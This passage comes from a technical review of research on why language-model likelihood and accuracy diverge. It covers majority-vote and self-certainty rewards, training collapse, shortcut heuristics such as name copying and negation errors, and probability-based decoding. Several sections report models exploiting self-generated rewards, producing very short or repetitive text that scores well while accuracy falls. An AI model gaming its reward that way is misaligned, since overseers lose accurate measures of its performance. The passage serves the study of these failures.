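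The average log-probability, which He and colleagues call trajectory-level entropy, equals the negative NLL per token of the model's own response. Majority vote works on final answers instead of tokens, so it raises the total probability of all responses that reach the favoured answer. None of the five formulas uses the correct answer.

### How majority voting sharpens a model

He and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, majority-vote training makes a model give its original favourite answer every time. This is sharpening, which moves probability towards outputs the model already prefers. The argument runs as follows:

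1. Training maximises the average reward minus β times a penalty for moving away from a starting model. The best possible result multiplies the starting probability of each response by e^(reward/β), then rescales the probabilities to add up to one.
2. Responses with the majority answer have a reward of 1 and all others 0. If p is the total probability of the majority answer, one complete update turns it into p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p). The odds of the majority answer therefore grow by a factor of e^(1/β).
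3. The model then votes again, and the next update starts from the new model. A real update goes only part of the way to the best result, but p still rises.
4. If the majority answer never changes and every update makes some minimum amount of progress, p approaches 1. When the updates are complete, the remaining probability eventually shrinks by a factor of about e^(−1/β) each time.
5. In the limit, only responses with the original majority answer remain, in the same proportions to one another as before.

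Models A and B from the first section, which had to add 17 and 25, illustrate what this does to accuracy. A's most probable answer was the correct one, "42", by a small margin, and B's was "32", also by a small margin. The table assumes complete updates with β = 1 and enough samples for each model's most probable answer to win the vote.

| Updates | A: probability of "42" | B: probability of "32" | B: probability of "42" |
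|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.04 |

The likelihood each model assigns to its own answers rises to about 0.95. But when we sample answers, A's accuracy rises from 40% to 93% and B's falls from 45% to 4%. Neither model's accuracy changes under greedy decoding, because A's most likely answer was already right and B's was already wrong.

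In the proof, the penalty at each update is relative to the current model. If it were always relative to the original model, training would stop at the values the table gives for one update.

To test the predicted sharpening, He and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on four problems, one at a time, with 1,024 samples per vote. Within 50 steps, the majority answer's share rose from between 7% and 15% to about 99%, and the majority answer never changed. In another experiment, they rewarded average log-probability on 25 problems, one at a time. Training corrected two wrong greedy answers, made one right answer wrong, and strengthened the model's original preference on the other 22 problems.

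### When accuracy rises and then falls

When He and colleagues instead trained the same model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on about 17,000 mathematics problems together, they used majority-vote rewards and tested it on the AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023 competitions. At first it did as well as or better than a model trained with correct answers. Then its accuracy fell on all three tests while the majority-vote reward kept rising.

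The team varied the sampling temperature, the size of each update batch, the penalty and the number of samples, and tuned each of the five rewards separately. These choices affected when performance declined, but it eventually declined under nearly every setting. Even with the most stable combination, it collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

The rewards failed in different ways. Performance declined most slowly with self-certainty and majority vote. The probability reward produced very short responses, because every extra token lowers the product of the token probabilities. Three tokens with probability 0.9 each score 0.73, while thirty tokens with probability 0.95 each score only 0.21. Token entropy and average log-probability produced repetitive text. If ten tokens have an average log-probability of −0.5, adding ninety repeated tokens at −0.01 improves the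 average to −0.059. Supervised loss has the same averaging problem, but here the model can add any number of easy tokens.

In a deliberately extreme test, the team collected eight answers to each of 1,024 problems, took the majority vote on each problem once, and updated the model 1,024 times using those votes. The majority-vote reward reached its maximum of 1, and accuracy on all three competitions fell to zero.

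The sharpening theorem alone does not predict such a complete failure. If every problem kept its original majority answer, accuracy on the training problems would settle at the share whose majority was right at the start. Accuracy can fall to almost nothing only if correct majorities become wrong, which breaks the theorem's assumption. This can happen because the model uses the same weights for every problem, so training on one changes the answers to others. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, saw an example when they trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions with majority votes. The model improved for a while, then collapsed after 500 steps as it converged on a single output, which guarantees agreement.

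How long a model can train before it collapses depends heavily on its earlier training. He and colleagues tracked reward accuracy, the share of rewards that match those based on the correct answers. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, it dropped to almost zero by step 200, but for a related model already fine-tuned on reasoning, it stayed above 0.8 throughout. Llama 3.1 8B collapsed by step 40, and a fine-tuned version lasted longer before it also collapsed. Across seven models, those that took longer to collapse also gained more from ordinary reinforcement learning with correct answers.

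Rahman and colleagues likewise found that majority voting brought lasting gains only to Qwen models with extra mathematical pretraining, while self-certainty rewards led to collapse in every setting. However, Llama 3.2 3B benefited from majority voting after the team fine-tuned it on written reasoning, though fine-tuning on final solutions alone did not help.

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of faulty rewards, quote several figures for such failures. The original papers measured different things:

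- Reward accuracy fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps in a majority-vote run by He and colleagues, while the majority-vote reward kept rising.
- The share of sampled answers that were right fell from 44.0% to 2.4% while the reward rose. This result comes from *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026), by Ye and colleagues.
- Models lost 21.6% of problems and newly learned only 0.7%, although pass@1 stayed flat or rose. Lin and colleagues reported this in a 2026 paper on the "correct-answer extinction window".
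- A model learned to exploit a self-certainty reward near step 100 when a frozen copy calculated the scores. When the model being trained calculated them, the reward held up for 150 steps. Zhao, Kang and colleagues ran this comparison in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, and longer runs by other teams did collapse.

Of these four results, only the fall from 44.0% to 2.4% directly measures the accuracy of the model's answers. The 0.48 figure measures how reliable the rewards were. Average single-attempt accuracy hid both the lost problems in Lin and colleagues' study and the decline in Chen and colleagues' supervised result.

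### Training that did not collapse

Training with a majority-vote reward can be much safer on small sets of problems. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base for 600 steps on sets of between 32 and 16,384 problems. Performance stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems, but with 512 or more, the reward stopped tracking correctness. The results for 32 and 512 problems held across three random seeds.

The team then chose 32 problems on which almost all the original majority votes were wrong. After 100 steps of training on them, none of the majority votes were correct, but accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 had still improved. The team suggests that the model memorised a few isolated answers without changing its general behaviour. Consistent with this, its output probabilities moved only about half as far from the original model's with 32 problems as with 512. But penalising this movement did not reliably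 prevent decline on the full set of about 17,000 problems, where performance eventually fell under nearly every setting the team tried.

These results favour test-time training, in which a model trains on the unlabelled questions it must answer. When the same model trained on the 40 problems of AMC 2023, its accuracy on both those problems and AIME 2024 rose and then held steady. Gupta and Joshi quote a larger gain from *TTRL* (Zuo et al., 2025), in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 12.9% to 40.2%.

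Even when training is stable, a model's samples can come to agree faster than its accuracy improves. Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *From the Inside Out*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on the AIME 2024 questions, using majority votes instead of correct answers. The share of samples that gave the majority answer rose much faster than in training with correct answers, and accuracy levelled off once that share reached its limit, at around step 125. In the paper's main results, majority-vote training raised accuracy from 7.5% to 22.1%, while training with correct answers raised it to 62.7%. The 62.7% is only an upper limit, because that model was trained on the test answers.

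Outside evidence can also help avoid collapse. According to Gupta and Joshi, obtaining correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse in one study when the researchers chose those problems carefully, but not when they chose them at random. In another study, a formal proof checker tested the majority answer before the model received a reward, and the results were about as good as with correct answers.

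### Why wrong votes can still help

Some rewards can still be correct when the majority answer is wrong. Suppose that in eight attempts, three give the wrong majority answer, four give other wrong answers and one is right. The rewards are wrong for the three majority responses, which receive one, and for the right response, which doesn't. They are correct for the other four, which receive nothing. Gupta and Joshi report that at the start of one run in *TTRL*, only 37% of majority answers were correct, but 92% of the rewards were.

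*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, October 2026) offers a further explanation. Each training step adds up the changes from many problems and applies the total to the shared weights. In the paper's measurements, a problem's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. The result therefore depends on whether the mistakes from different problems add up or cancel out.

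Suppose correct rewards push the model 0.15 units per problem in a common direction. Suppose also that on 30% of problems, a wrong vote adds an error of 1 unit, and that these errors point in unrelated directions. The useful push then grows in proportion to the number of problems, while the combined error grows only with the square root of that number.

| Problems in the batch | Combined useful push | Combined error if directions are unrelated | Combined error if all point the same way |
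|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.4 | 2.2 | 4.8 |
| 256 | 38.4 | 8.8 | 76.8 |

In a batch of 256 problems, the useful push is more than four times as large as the unrelated errors. If the errors all point the same way, they are twice as large as the push at any batch size.

To test this account, Wilson and colleagues calculated updates from the same responses using different rewards. They compared the updates' directions by cosine, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones, and corrected for noise from which problems were sampled. Across five Qwen and Llama models, the cosine between majority-vote and correct-answer updates was between 0.997 and 1.013; the correction can push an estimate slightly above 1. The table gives results for Qwen3-1.7B-Base.

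| Reward | Share of rewards that are wrong | Cosine with the correct update |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 0.997 |
| Correct rewards, about 20% reversed at random | 20.4% | 1.011 |
| Correct rewards, about 20% reversed according to length | 20.4% | 0.287 |
| Correct rewards, about 30% reversed according to length | 31.4% | −0.129 |
| Self-certainty | not applicable | 0.902 |

The length rule marked the longest correct responses as wrong and the shortest incorrect ones as right, so its errors pushed the model toward shorter responses on every problem. Self-certainty has a similar weakness because it favours confident responses on every problem. After Wilson and colleagues adjusted self-certainty for length, its cosine rose to 0.969, still below that of majority vote.

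They then trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 20 steps. On 500 test problems, single-attempt accuracy rose by 24 percentage points when training used majority votes and by 26 when it used correct answers. But the accuracy of the most common answer among 64 samples rose from 74.7% to only 77.2% with majority votes, compared with 84.5% with correct answers. Majority-vote training therefore mostly made the model give its existing best answer more often, as the sharpening theorem predicts. However, of 66 difficult test problems whose majority answer was wrong at first, 13 ended with a correct majority, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce, which the theorem cannot explain.

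Wilson and colleagues expect self-generated rewards to fail when many problems share the same mistake, or when a model returns to the same problems until its errors accumulate. The 32-problem runs by He and colleagues seem to contradict the second prediction, because the model saw each problem about 600 times without collapsing. But a model can avoid collapse and still do worse than one trained with correct answers, and He and colleagues did not measure the direction of the errors.

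The experiments differed in length, which may explain why one team found useful updates and the other found collapse. Wilson and colleagues stopped after 20 steps, by which time the entropy of their model's outputs had begun to rise sharply. Between steps 3 and 11, the errors had already accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would. Even a small shared error could become large over the hundreds of steps in He and colleagues' runs.

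## What heuristics the models follow

Likelihood may improve while accuracy falls because models learn heuristics, simple rules that predict most text but fail at the task. For example, names often recur in ordinary writing, so a model that copies earlier names will predict many words correctly. But copying produces mistakes when the question calls for a different name. Researchers have good evidence that models follow rules like this, but the evidence that these same rules lower the loss is mostly indirect.

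### What the explanation predicts

Suppose a rule gives the right next word in 95% of the cases where it applies. A model gives the rule's word a probability of w and the only alternative 1 − w. If training raises w from 0.4 to 0.9, the average loss falls from 0.90 to 0.22. But on the 5% of cases that break the rule, the probability of the right word falls from 0.6 to 0.1, and greedy decoding goes from always right to always wrong. On a test made up entirely of such cases, accuracy would fall from 100% to 0% while the likelihood of general text improved.

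If this explanation is correct, the model's mistakes should match the rule's answers. On a two-option test where the rule always points to the wrong option, accuracy should fall below one half. The model should also do well on similar questions where the rule gives the right answer. Switching off the parts of the model that carry out the rule should improve accuracy on the exceptions and worsen the loss on ordinary text.

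If a model's mistakes were scattered over many wrong answers, or were just as common where the heuristic and the task give the same answer, the heuristic would not be causing them. The heuristic also could not explain the improved likelihood if switching it off left the loss on ordinary text unchanged.

Simple rules account for much of what models predict. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) studied more than 1,400 saved copies of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They took words from ordinary web sentences and calculated how common each word is, how often it follows the four words before it, and how close it is in meaning to the preceding words. A weighted sum of these scores explained up to 98% of the variation in the log-probabilities that a model gave the words. The share explained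 was highest early in training and then declined, but after the first steps it never fell below half.

These percentages measure how closely a model's predictions resemble those of the rules, and a resemblance doesn't prove that the model computes the rules internally. Michaelov and colleagues did not compare loss with accuracy on tasks. They noticed, however, that the match weakened most in the largest Pythia models, which by then were doing better than smaller ones on standard tests. This suggests that models go beyond simple rules as they become more capable.

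### A preference for the wrong name

The most detailed evidence comes from Pythia, a family of open models whose developers released saved copies from throughout training. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) gave these models unfinished sentences. In one, Mary and John go to a store, and the sentence stops after "John gave a drink to". The sensible continuation is Mary, who has been named once, rather than John, who has been named twice. Dahiya and Blondin counted an answer as correct if the model gave the right name a higher probability than the repeated one.

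Accuracy on this forced choice began near one half, fell well below it, and later rose almost to 1. For the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, accuracy was lowest at training step 2,000, at 0.317. Over the same period, the model's loss on a fixed sample of text from the Pile, the collection used to train Pythia, fell steadily, from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 3.14 at step 2,000 and 2.68 at step 10,000.

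The dip also appears in other training runs and on other sentences. In nine other runs, with different random seeds, data orders or starting parameters, the lowest accuracy ranged from 14.7% to 36.3%. With new names and sentence templates, it was 34.2%. On 34 sentences that Dahiya and Blondin wrote by hand with more varied wording, the model chose correctly 2.9% of the time.

The loss in this comparison measures the likelihood of general text, not of the correct names, but the paper's figures also allow a rough comparison between accuracy and the correct name's likelihood. An untrained Pythia model spreads its probability almost evenly over about 50,000 tokens, so each name starts at roughly 0.00002. At step 2,000, the correct name had an average probability of 0.0118 and the repeated name 0.0238. The correct name had become several hundred times more probable, while accuracy had fallen from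 about one half to 0.317.

Most of that rise probably came from the model learning that a name could fit at that point in the sentence, which would make both names more probable. Greedy decoding produced a word other than these two names in 98.67% of cases, so the dip describes the model's preference between the names, not what it would have written.

### How the researchers traced the mistake

To find the cause, Dahiya and Blondin intervened on attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information from earlier words to the current one. They measured the effects with the logit difference:

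logit difference = ln(probability of the correct name / probability of the repeated name)

Pythia 160M's average logit difference fell to a low of −0.753, a difference at which the correct name is about half as probable as the repeated one.

To find heads that were making the answer worse, they replaced the output of each of Pythia 160M's 144 heads in turn on one set of prompts. They selected the 21 whose replacement helped the correct name. They then replaced the outputs of all 21 at the end of the sentence with each head's average output on separate prompts where no name was repeated. Using an average avoided introducing another specific name. On new names and templates, this raised the logit difference by 0.804, which more than doubles the odds in favour of the correct name.

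The choice of heads mattered. Dahiya and Blondin assembled 200 other sets of heads from the same layers, matched for features such as how much attention they paid to each name. On a common set of prompts, replacing the original 21 heads raised the logit difference by 1.092, while replacing a matched set never raised it by more than 0.056. In a second 160M model that they trained separately, however, the best matched set had almost the same effect as the chosen set.

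These results show that the heads favour the repeated name, but not that they copy it. To test for copying, Dahiya and Blondin kept the prompt's words the same and changed only the information that these heads read from the name's first mention, replacing it with information from a prompt that had a different name there. The logit of the repeated name fell by 2.025 and that of the substituted name rose by 2.257, so the heads were passing on whatever name they read. If they had simply boosted whichever name was repeated, the substitution should have made little difference.

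In the last experiment, Dahiya and Blondin investigated why accuracy later recovered. In the fully trained 160M model, one head strongly lowers the probability of the repeated name, and from the end of the sentence it directs 93% of its attention to that name's second mention. That share was less than 1% at step 2,000 and 85% at step 3,000, as accuracy recovered. They copied the trained head's parameters into the early model, left everything else unchanged, and ran the model normally.

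| | Pythia 160M | Pythia 410M | Pythia 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest accuracy | 0.317 | 0.293 | 0.363 |
| Logit difference at that point | −0.753 | −0.702 | −0.543 |
| Change after replacing the copying heads | +0.804 | +0.285 | +0.381 |
| Logit difference after the transplant | +0.849 | +1.876 | +0.984 |
| Accuracy after the transplant | 0.687 | 0.893 | 0.810 |
| Share of the gap to the fully trained model closed | 35.3% | 67.9% | 40.5% |

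The transplant reversed the models' average preference at all three sizes, while transplanting eight randomly chosen heads closed at most 10.7% of the gap. Multiplying the early head's output by 16 in the 160M model raised accuracy only to 0.363, so the early head was not just a weaker version of the later one. The early models could copy names but had not yet learned when to suppress a name.

This is strong evidence that a copying rule caused the wrong answers. It is less certain that the rule also lowered the loss. Copying names probably helps a model predict ordinary text, but testing this directly would require switching off the same heads and measuring the loss on the Pile again. Dahiya and Blondin also leave open why copying develops before suppression. The conflict between loss and accuracy was temporary. Both improved after step 2,000, so the model could reach a lower loss without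 continuing to make the mistake.

Parts of the pattern also appear outside the Pythia family. Early in training, two independently trained GPT-2 models also preferred the repeated name, and the head that would later suppress it had almost no effect. OLMo-1B scored 0.437 at an early checkpoint and 1.000 at the end of training. But Dahiya and Blondin tested the full account of copying followed by suppression only in the three Pythia models in the table.

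### Answers that ignore "not"

A similar conflict can persist in fully trained models. One of the inverse-scaling tasks described earlier depended on the word "not". Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, examined the internals of six open models to see how they handle negation. They wrote 162 questions in four formats each, with a plain and a negated version. For example, a model might have to complete "An animal that cannot fly is a". They counted the answer as correct if the model gave the right word a higher probability than the word that would be right without the negation.

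The models did well on the plain questions but scored close to one half on the negated ones. Their probabilities were not random, however. In at least 95% of pairs, adding the negation raised the probability of the right answer relative to the wrong one, but often by too little to change which was more probable.

The team then blocked attention in the later layers. From a chosen layer onwards, the last word of the prompt could attend only to itself and to an uninformative token at the start, so it could no longer receive information from the rest of the sentence.

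| Model | Plain questions | Negated questions | Negated questions, later attention blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 95.2% | 50.5% | 67.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5% | 57.6% | 65.4% |
| Qwen3 | 91.8% | 55.7% | 64.2% |
| Gemma 2 | 96.5% | 49.7% | 66.1% |
| Mistral v0.1 | 96.3% | 45.2% | 65.9% |
| OLMo 2 | 96.3% | 54.0% | 68.7% |

Removing part of a model helped here, although it would normally be expected to make the model worse. This suggests that the later layers were promoting a word associated with the sentence, such as "bird" after "fly", and overriding a better answer from the middle layers. The gain is probably exaggerated, because Zhou and colleagues chose each model's best layer using the same questions on which they report its results. Even with the reported gain, about a third of the answers remained wrong, so favoring associated words is at most part of the problem.

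Saved copies of OLMo 2 show that the bias arose early in training. Accuracy on negated questions dropped sharply, then recovered and levelled off, much as Pythia's accuracy on names did. The study did not measure loss, so it supports the explanation's claim about accuracy but does not test its claim about likelihood. The models are also small by current standards, so the results may not apply to today's strongest systems.

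### Misleading cues in demonstrations

A model can also pick up a heuristic from its prompt. In *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) planted cues in otherwise correct demonstrations. In a prompt with labelled reviews, for example, they might add the sentence "This is a shortcut." to every positive review. The model could then learn either to judge what a review says or to answer "positive" whenever it sees the sentence. To find out which it had learned, the team added the same sentence to negative reviews and asked the model to classify them.

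GPT2-large's accuracy on one set of film reviews fell from 63.5% to 22.0% when the cue was a single common word. Random guessing would score about 50%, so the model was mostly giving the answer that the cue suggested.

The planted sentence might have lowered accuracy by making the demonstrations confusing. To check, Tang and colleagues kept the sentence in the demonstrations but removed it from the reviews the models had to classify. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for the OPT models.

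| Model | Film reviews, cue in demonstrations only | Film reviews, cue also in the query | Product reviews, cue in demonstrations only | Product reviews, cue also in the query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | −0.1 | −21.8 | −4.3 | −49.8 |
| OPT-2.7B | +3.4 | −27.4 | −0.4 | −58.6 |
| OPT-6.7B | −4.9 | −23.6 | −2.4 | −49.2 |
| OPT-13B | −3.6 | −33.7 | +4.4 | −34.6 |

The cue did little damage when it appeared only in the demonstrations, and adding it only to the queries changed accuracy by less than 4 points. So the models had learned a link between the cue and the label, from as few as four demonstrations. In prompts with eight demonstrations, one with the cue was enough to cause a large drop in accuracy. Less artificial cues also lowered accuracy, such as a Shakespearean style used only in reviews with one of the labels.

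Tang and colleagues conclude that larger models rely more on such cues. Their results on film reviews broadly fit this, but on product reviews the largest OPT model had the smallest drop. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024), a survey of related work, cites several other studies in which larger models were more prone to shortcuts. One suggested reason is that larger models are better at learning new links between inputs and labels from a prompt, including misleading ones.

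Planted cues could easily make likelihood and accuracy diverge. A model that has learned to use the cue can predict the labels of later demonstrations more confidently, so the likelihood of those labels should rise. Its accuracy would fall only on queries where the cue indicates the wrong label. Tang and colleagues measured only accuracy, but anyone repeating the experiment with an open model could measure both.

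### A counting rule for parity

Some heuristics are perfectly accurate on the training data, so the loss doesn't reveal a problem. In *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models*, Anil, Wu and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned Google's LaMDA models on parity, the odd-or-even task described earlier. Reading the digits in order and switching between "even" and "odd" at each 1 works for strings of any length. The team trained the models on strings of 10 to 21 digits and tested them on strings of up to 40. Models with 244 million and 64 billion parameters failed in much the same way outside the training lengths.

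A second experiment ruled out length as an explanation by giving every string 30 digits and varying only the number of ones. The models trained on strings with 10 to 20 ones and were then tested on strings with 1 to 30. They were always right within the training range but did no better than chance outside it.

Anil and colleagues infer that the models count all the ones at once and convert the total into an answer. If a model has learned separately that 13 is odd and 14 is even, that doesn't help it classify 25. The mistakes fit this account, because outside the training range the models tended to give one fixed answer for strings with many ones and another for strings with few. Either answer is right for every second total, so accuracy averages one half. But the team did not look for the counting rule inside the models or try switching it off, so the evidence is weaker than for name copying.

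The counting rule also differs from name copying in that accuracy on unfamiliar strings falls only to chance, because the rule doesn't point consistently to the wrong answer. The experiment shows that you can't tell from the loss on familiar strings which rule a model has learned. Models with nearly the same loss on the training range performed very differently outside it, depending only on settings such as the learning rate and batch size. The experiment doesn't show accuracy getting worse as the loss improves.

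### Why training can favour a repetitive step

Heuristics can arise even when the training text is full of correct reasoning. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) proves a result about a model that learns from worked solutions. At some point in each solution, the writer takes either a useful step that depends on the problem or an easy step that is always the same, such as restating a known fact.

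Suppose there are n equally common kinds of problem, each with its own useful step. The writer takes the easy step with probability p and the useful one with probability 1 − p. Now suppose the model can't tell the kinds of problem apart, so it must use the same probabilities for all of them. If it gives the easy step probability q₀ and the useful steps q₁ to qₙ, its average loss is

loss = −p ln q₀ − ((1 − p)/n) × (ln q₁ + … + ln qₙ)

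The loss is lowest when each probability equals that step's overall frequency in the training text. The easy step therefore gets probability p, and each useful step gets (1 − p)/n. The easy step is the most probable whenever n > (1 − p)/p.

With p = 0.3, three kinds of problem are enough for this to happen, although the writer takes the useful step 70% of the time. The table uses five kinds.

| Model | Probability of the easy step | Probability of the right useful step | Loss | Greedy decoding takes the right useful step |
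|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can't tell problems apart, underestimates the easy step | 0.10 | 0.18 | 1.89 | On one kind of problem in five |
| Can't tell problems apart, lowest possible loss | 0.30 | 0.14 | 1.74 | Never |
| Can tell problems apart | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.61 | Always |

Moving from the first row to the second lowers the loss but removes what little success greedy decoding had. The loss reflects the likelihood of the writer's whole solution, including the easy steps, so it falls even though the useful step becomes less likely. The third row shows that learning the right step also lowers the loss, and by a wide margin. The repetitive answer has the advantage only because the model has failed to learn the difficult distinction.

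Pipis and colleagues tested this with a small transformer that had to navigate graphs in which a start point led to a junction with five branches, one of which ended at the goal. The training examples moved towards the goal 70% of the time and returned to the start 30% of the time. Choosing the right branch was hard to learn when the branches were long. Under greedy decoding, the model then looped between the start and the junction and reached the goal in only 5.5% of cases, compared with 20% for picking a branch at random. With shorter branches, the choice was easier to learn, the looping disappeared, and accuracy was nearly perfect. The training examples returned to the start equally often in both versions, so the difference in looping came from how hard the choice was to learn.

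Real models show some of the same signs. On AIME problems, OpenThinker3-1.5B got stuck repeating itself in 30% of its greedy answers, compared with 4% for QwQ-32B, the larger model whose solutions it had learned from. The team took one of the smaller model's answers at the point where it began to loop and had each model continue it 50 times at a temperature of 0.7. GPT-5 graded the continuations and found a useful insight in 34 of the larger model's 50 and one of the smaller model's 50. This result fits the proposition, but it comes from a single problem, and nobody can list all the possible next steps in a real solution the way the proof does.

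Loops tend to strengthen once they start. In the two looping answers that Pipis and colleagues examined closely, the probability of the most likely next token rose towards 1 as the repetition went on. The model therefore assigned its own output the highest likelihood where it was making no progress.

### Several valid solutions

A model can loop or give wrong answers without falling back on an easy rule, if several next steps are equally good and it gives one of them a slightly higher probability. Pipis and colleagues created this situation by changing the training examples to show random attempts at branches until one led to the goal, so that no choice at the junction was hard to learn. Under greedy decoding, the model still looped and reached the goal only 44.4% of the time, because it kept returning to the branch with the slightly higher probability.

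Sampling distinguishes the two cases. When all the branches were equally good first choices, sampling raised accuracy to about 99%, with answers as short as an ideal learner's. When the right branch was hard to identify, sampling reduced looping but did not supply the missing knowledge, so accuracy rose only to about chance. In a version whose training examples sometimes explored wrong branches, accuracy reached 72% at a temperature of 1, but the answers were 2.7 times as long as an ideal learner's.

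The name experiments deal with this problem differently, by comparing only the probabilities of the two names. The sentence about Mary and John could reasonably continue with "her" or "the clerk", and the model usually preferred some word other than either name. But these alternatives don't affect which of the two names is more probable, so they can't explain why the model favoured the wrong name.

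### Formatting, noise and long prompts

Likelihood can also improve because a model has learned the format of an answer. This almost certainly happened with the two names, which both became far more probable as Pythia learned where names go. But learning the format should help both names about equally, so it can't push accuracy below one half. Learning the format therefore explains the rise in likelihood, and the heuristic in the copying heads explains the fall in accuracy. Separating the two effects in long written solutions would require measuring the loss on routine and decisive tokens before and after switching off a suspected heuristic.

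Noisy or confusing demonstrations should make a model less accurate on all queries, as random labels usually did in the experiments by Kossen and colleagues. In Tang and colleagues' control, however, accuracy barely changed when the query lacked the cue. It fell sharply only when the cue was present and pointed to the wrong label, as we would expect from cue following but not from noise alone.

Attention spread over a long prompt also cannot explain most of these results. The name and negation prompts are single sentences. A plain question and its negated version differ by about one word, yet accuracy on them differs by 36 to 51 percentage points. In Anil and colleagues' second parity experiment, every string had the same length.

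However, long prompts can also lower accuracy without offering a misleading rule to follow, as happened when Yuan and colleagues inserted blank spaces between demonstrations. The earlier cases in which accuracy fell as researchers added correct demonstrations could therefore be due to either heuristics or diluted attention. Researchers could test this by planting a cue and varying the length of the prompt. If diluted attention is responsible, accuracy should fall on all queries as the prompt gets longer. If the model is following the cue, accuracy should fall where the cue is wrong and hold steady or rise where it is right.

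## Whether a model's more probable answers are more often right

Many decoding methods steer a model towards outputs that it gives a high probability. They don't change the model's weights or use reference answers, so they improve accuracy only if outputs with a higher own-output likelihood are more often correct. This is often true when we compare a model's answers to different questions, but among several answers to the same question, the more probable ones are often no better. All likelihoods in this section are own-output likelihoods, calculated from the model's probabilities before any change of temperature.

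### Likelier but worse translations

Machine translation researchers encountered this problem years ago. Their systems used beam search, which extends several partial translations at once and keeps the K most probable at each step. Setting K = 1 gives greedy decoding, and a larger K usually finds more probable translations. But *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (2017) found that in almost all cases quality fell once K passed an optimum, usually between 30 and 50. *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation* (2018) increased K from 10 to 1,000 in a Russian-to-English system, and its BLEU score fell by more than 20 points. The output then had less than a third as many words as the correct translations, and 37.3% of the translations were empty.

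Short outputs have an advantage here, as they did under the probability reward described earlier. A 20-token translation with a probability of 0.7 per token has a total probability of about 0.0008. If the system assigns a probability of 0.001 to stopping immediately, the empty translation is more probable. Greedy decoding would not choose it, because many first words have a probability above 0.001, but a wide beam can keep it as a candidate until the end of the search.

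*On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (2019) used an exact search to find the most probable translation of each sentence. Beam search missed that translation more than half the time, which often helped, because the most probable translation was frequently empty.

Length caused part of the decline. *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation* (2018) traced another part to training data in which some "translations" were copies of the source sentence. Wider beams produced such copies more often, but improved BLEU when the training data was clean.

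### Three ways to get more probable answers

Low-temperature sampling raises each next-token probability to a power α above 1 and rescales, which corresponds to a temperature of 1/α. Best-of-N sampling, in the version that matters here, draws N responses and keeps the most probable. Power sampling, which Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, proposed as a way to improve reasoning without training, applies the power to whole responses:

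p_α(response) = p(response)^α / (sum of p^α over all possible responses)

An example adapted from Karan and Du shows how the methods differ. A model writes two tokens, each a or b, and never writes aa. The table uses α = 2 and N = 2.

| Response | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | Best of two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ab | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| ba | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
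| bb | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.16 |

Low-temperature sampling adjusts the probabilities of only the next token. It makes b more likely as the first token, because two responses begin with b, and so makes the most probable response rarer. In practice a lower temperature usually gives more probable responses, but this is not guaranteed.

Power sampling does come with a guarantee. Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, show how the average of any property f of the responses to one prompt changes as α increases:

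rate of change of the average of f = covariance of f and ln p(response)

If f is the log-probability, the right-hand side is a variance, which is never negative, so average log-probability cannot fall. If f is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, its average is accuracy. Accuracy rises only if the right answers to that prompt tend to be more probable than the wrong ones. In the example, power sampling raises accuracy from 44% to 55% if ab is right, and lowers it from 28% to 22% if ba is right. Whether best-of-N raises accuracy depends on the same relation, because it also selects by probability alone.

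### Four levels of comparison

Zenn and Geiping compare probability with correctness at four levels: between prompts, between settings of one decoding method, between methods, and between answers to one prompt. Different levels can give different results even on the same data. Suppose a model gives eight responses to an easy question and eight to a hard one. The table shows two invented datasets.

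| Question | Log-probability of each response | Responses | Right in dataset 1 | Right in dataset 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | −10 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Easy | −20 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Hard | −30 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Hard | −40 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

In dataset 1, the four levels give these results:

- **Between prompts:** Over all 16 responses, log-probability and correctness have a correlation of 0.45, because the responses to the easy question are both more probable and more often right.
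- **Between settings:** If best-of-N draws from these responses, raising N from 1 to 8 raises the average log-probability from −25 to about −20. Accuracy stays at 50%.
- **Between methods:** Power sampling with α = 2 multiplies the odds of the more probable kind of response by e^10, or about 22,000. It also reaches an average of about −20, compared with −25 for ordinary sampling, and an accuracy of 50%.
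- **Between answers to one prompt:** The correlation is zero for both questions.

Choosing answers by probability works worse on Dataset 2. The correlation between probability and correctness is 0.22 over all 16 responses, but −0.58 within each question. Picking the most probable of eight responses (best-of-8) would therefore halve accuracy, to about 25%.

### Results from 14 models

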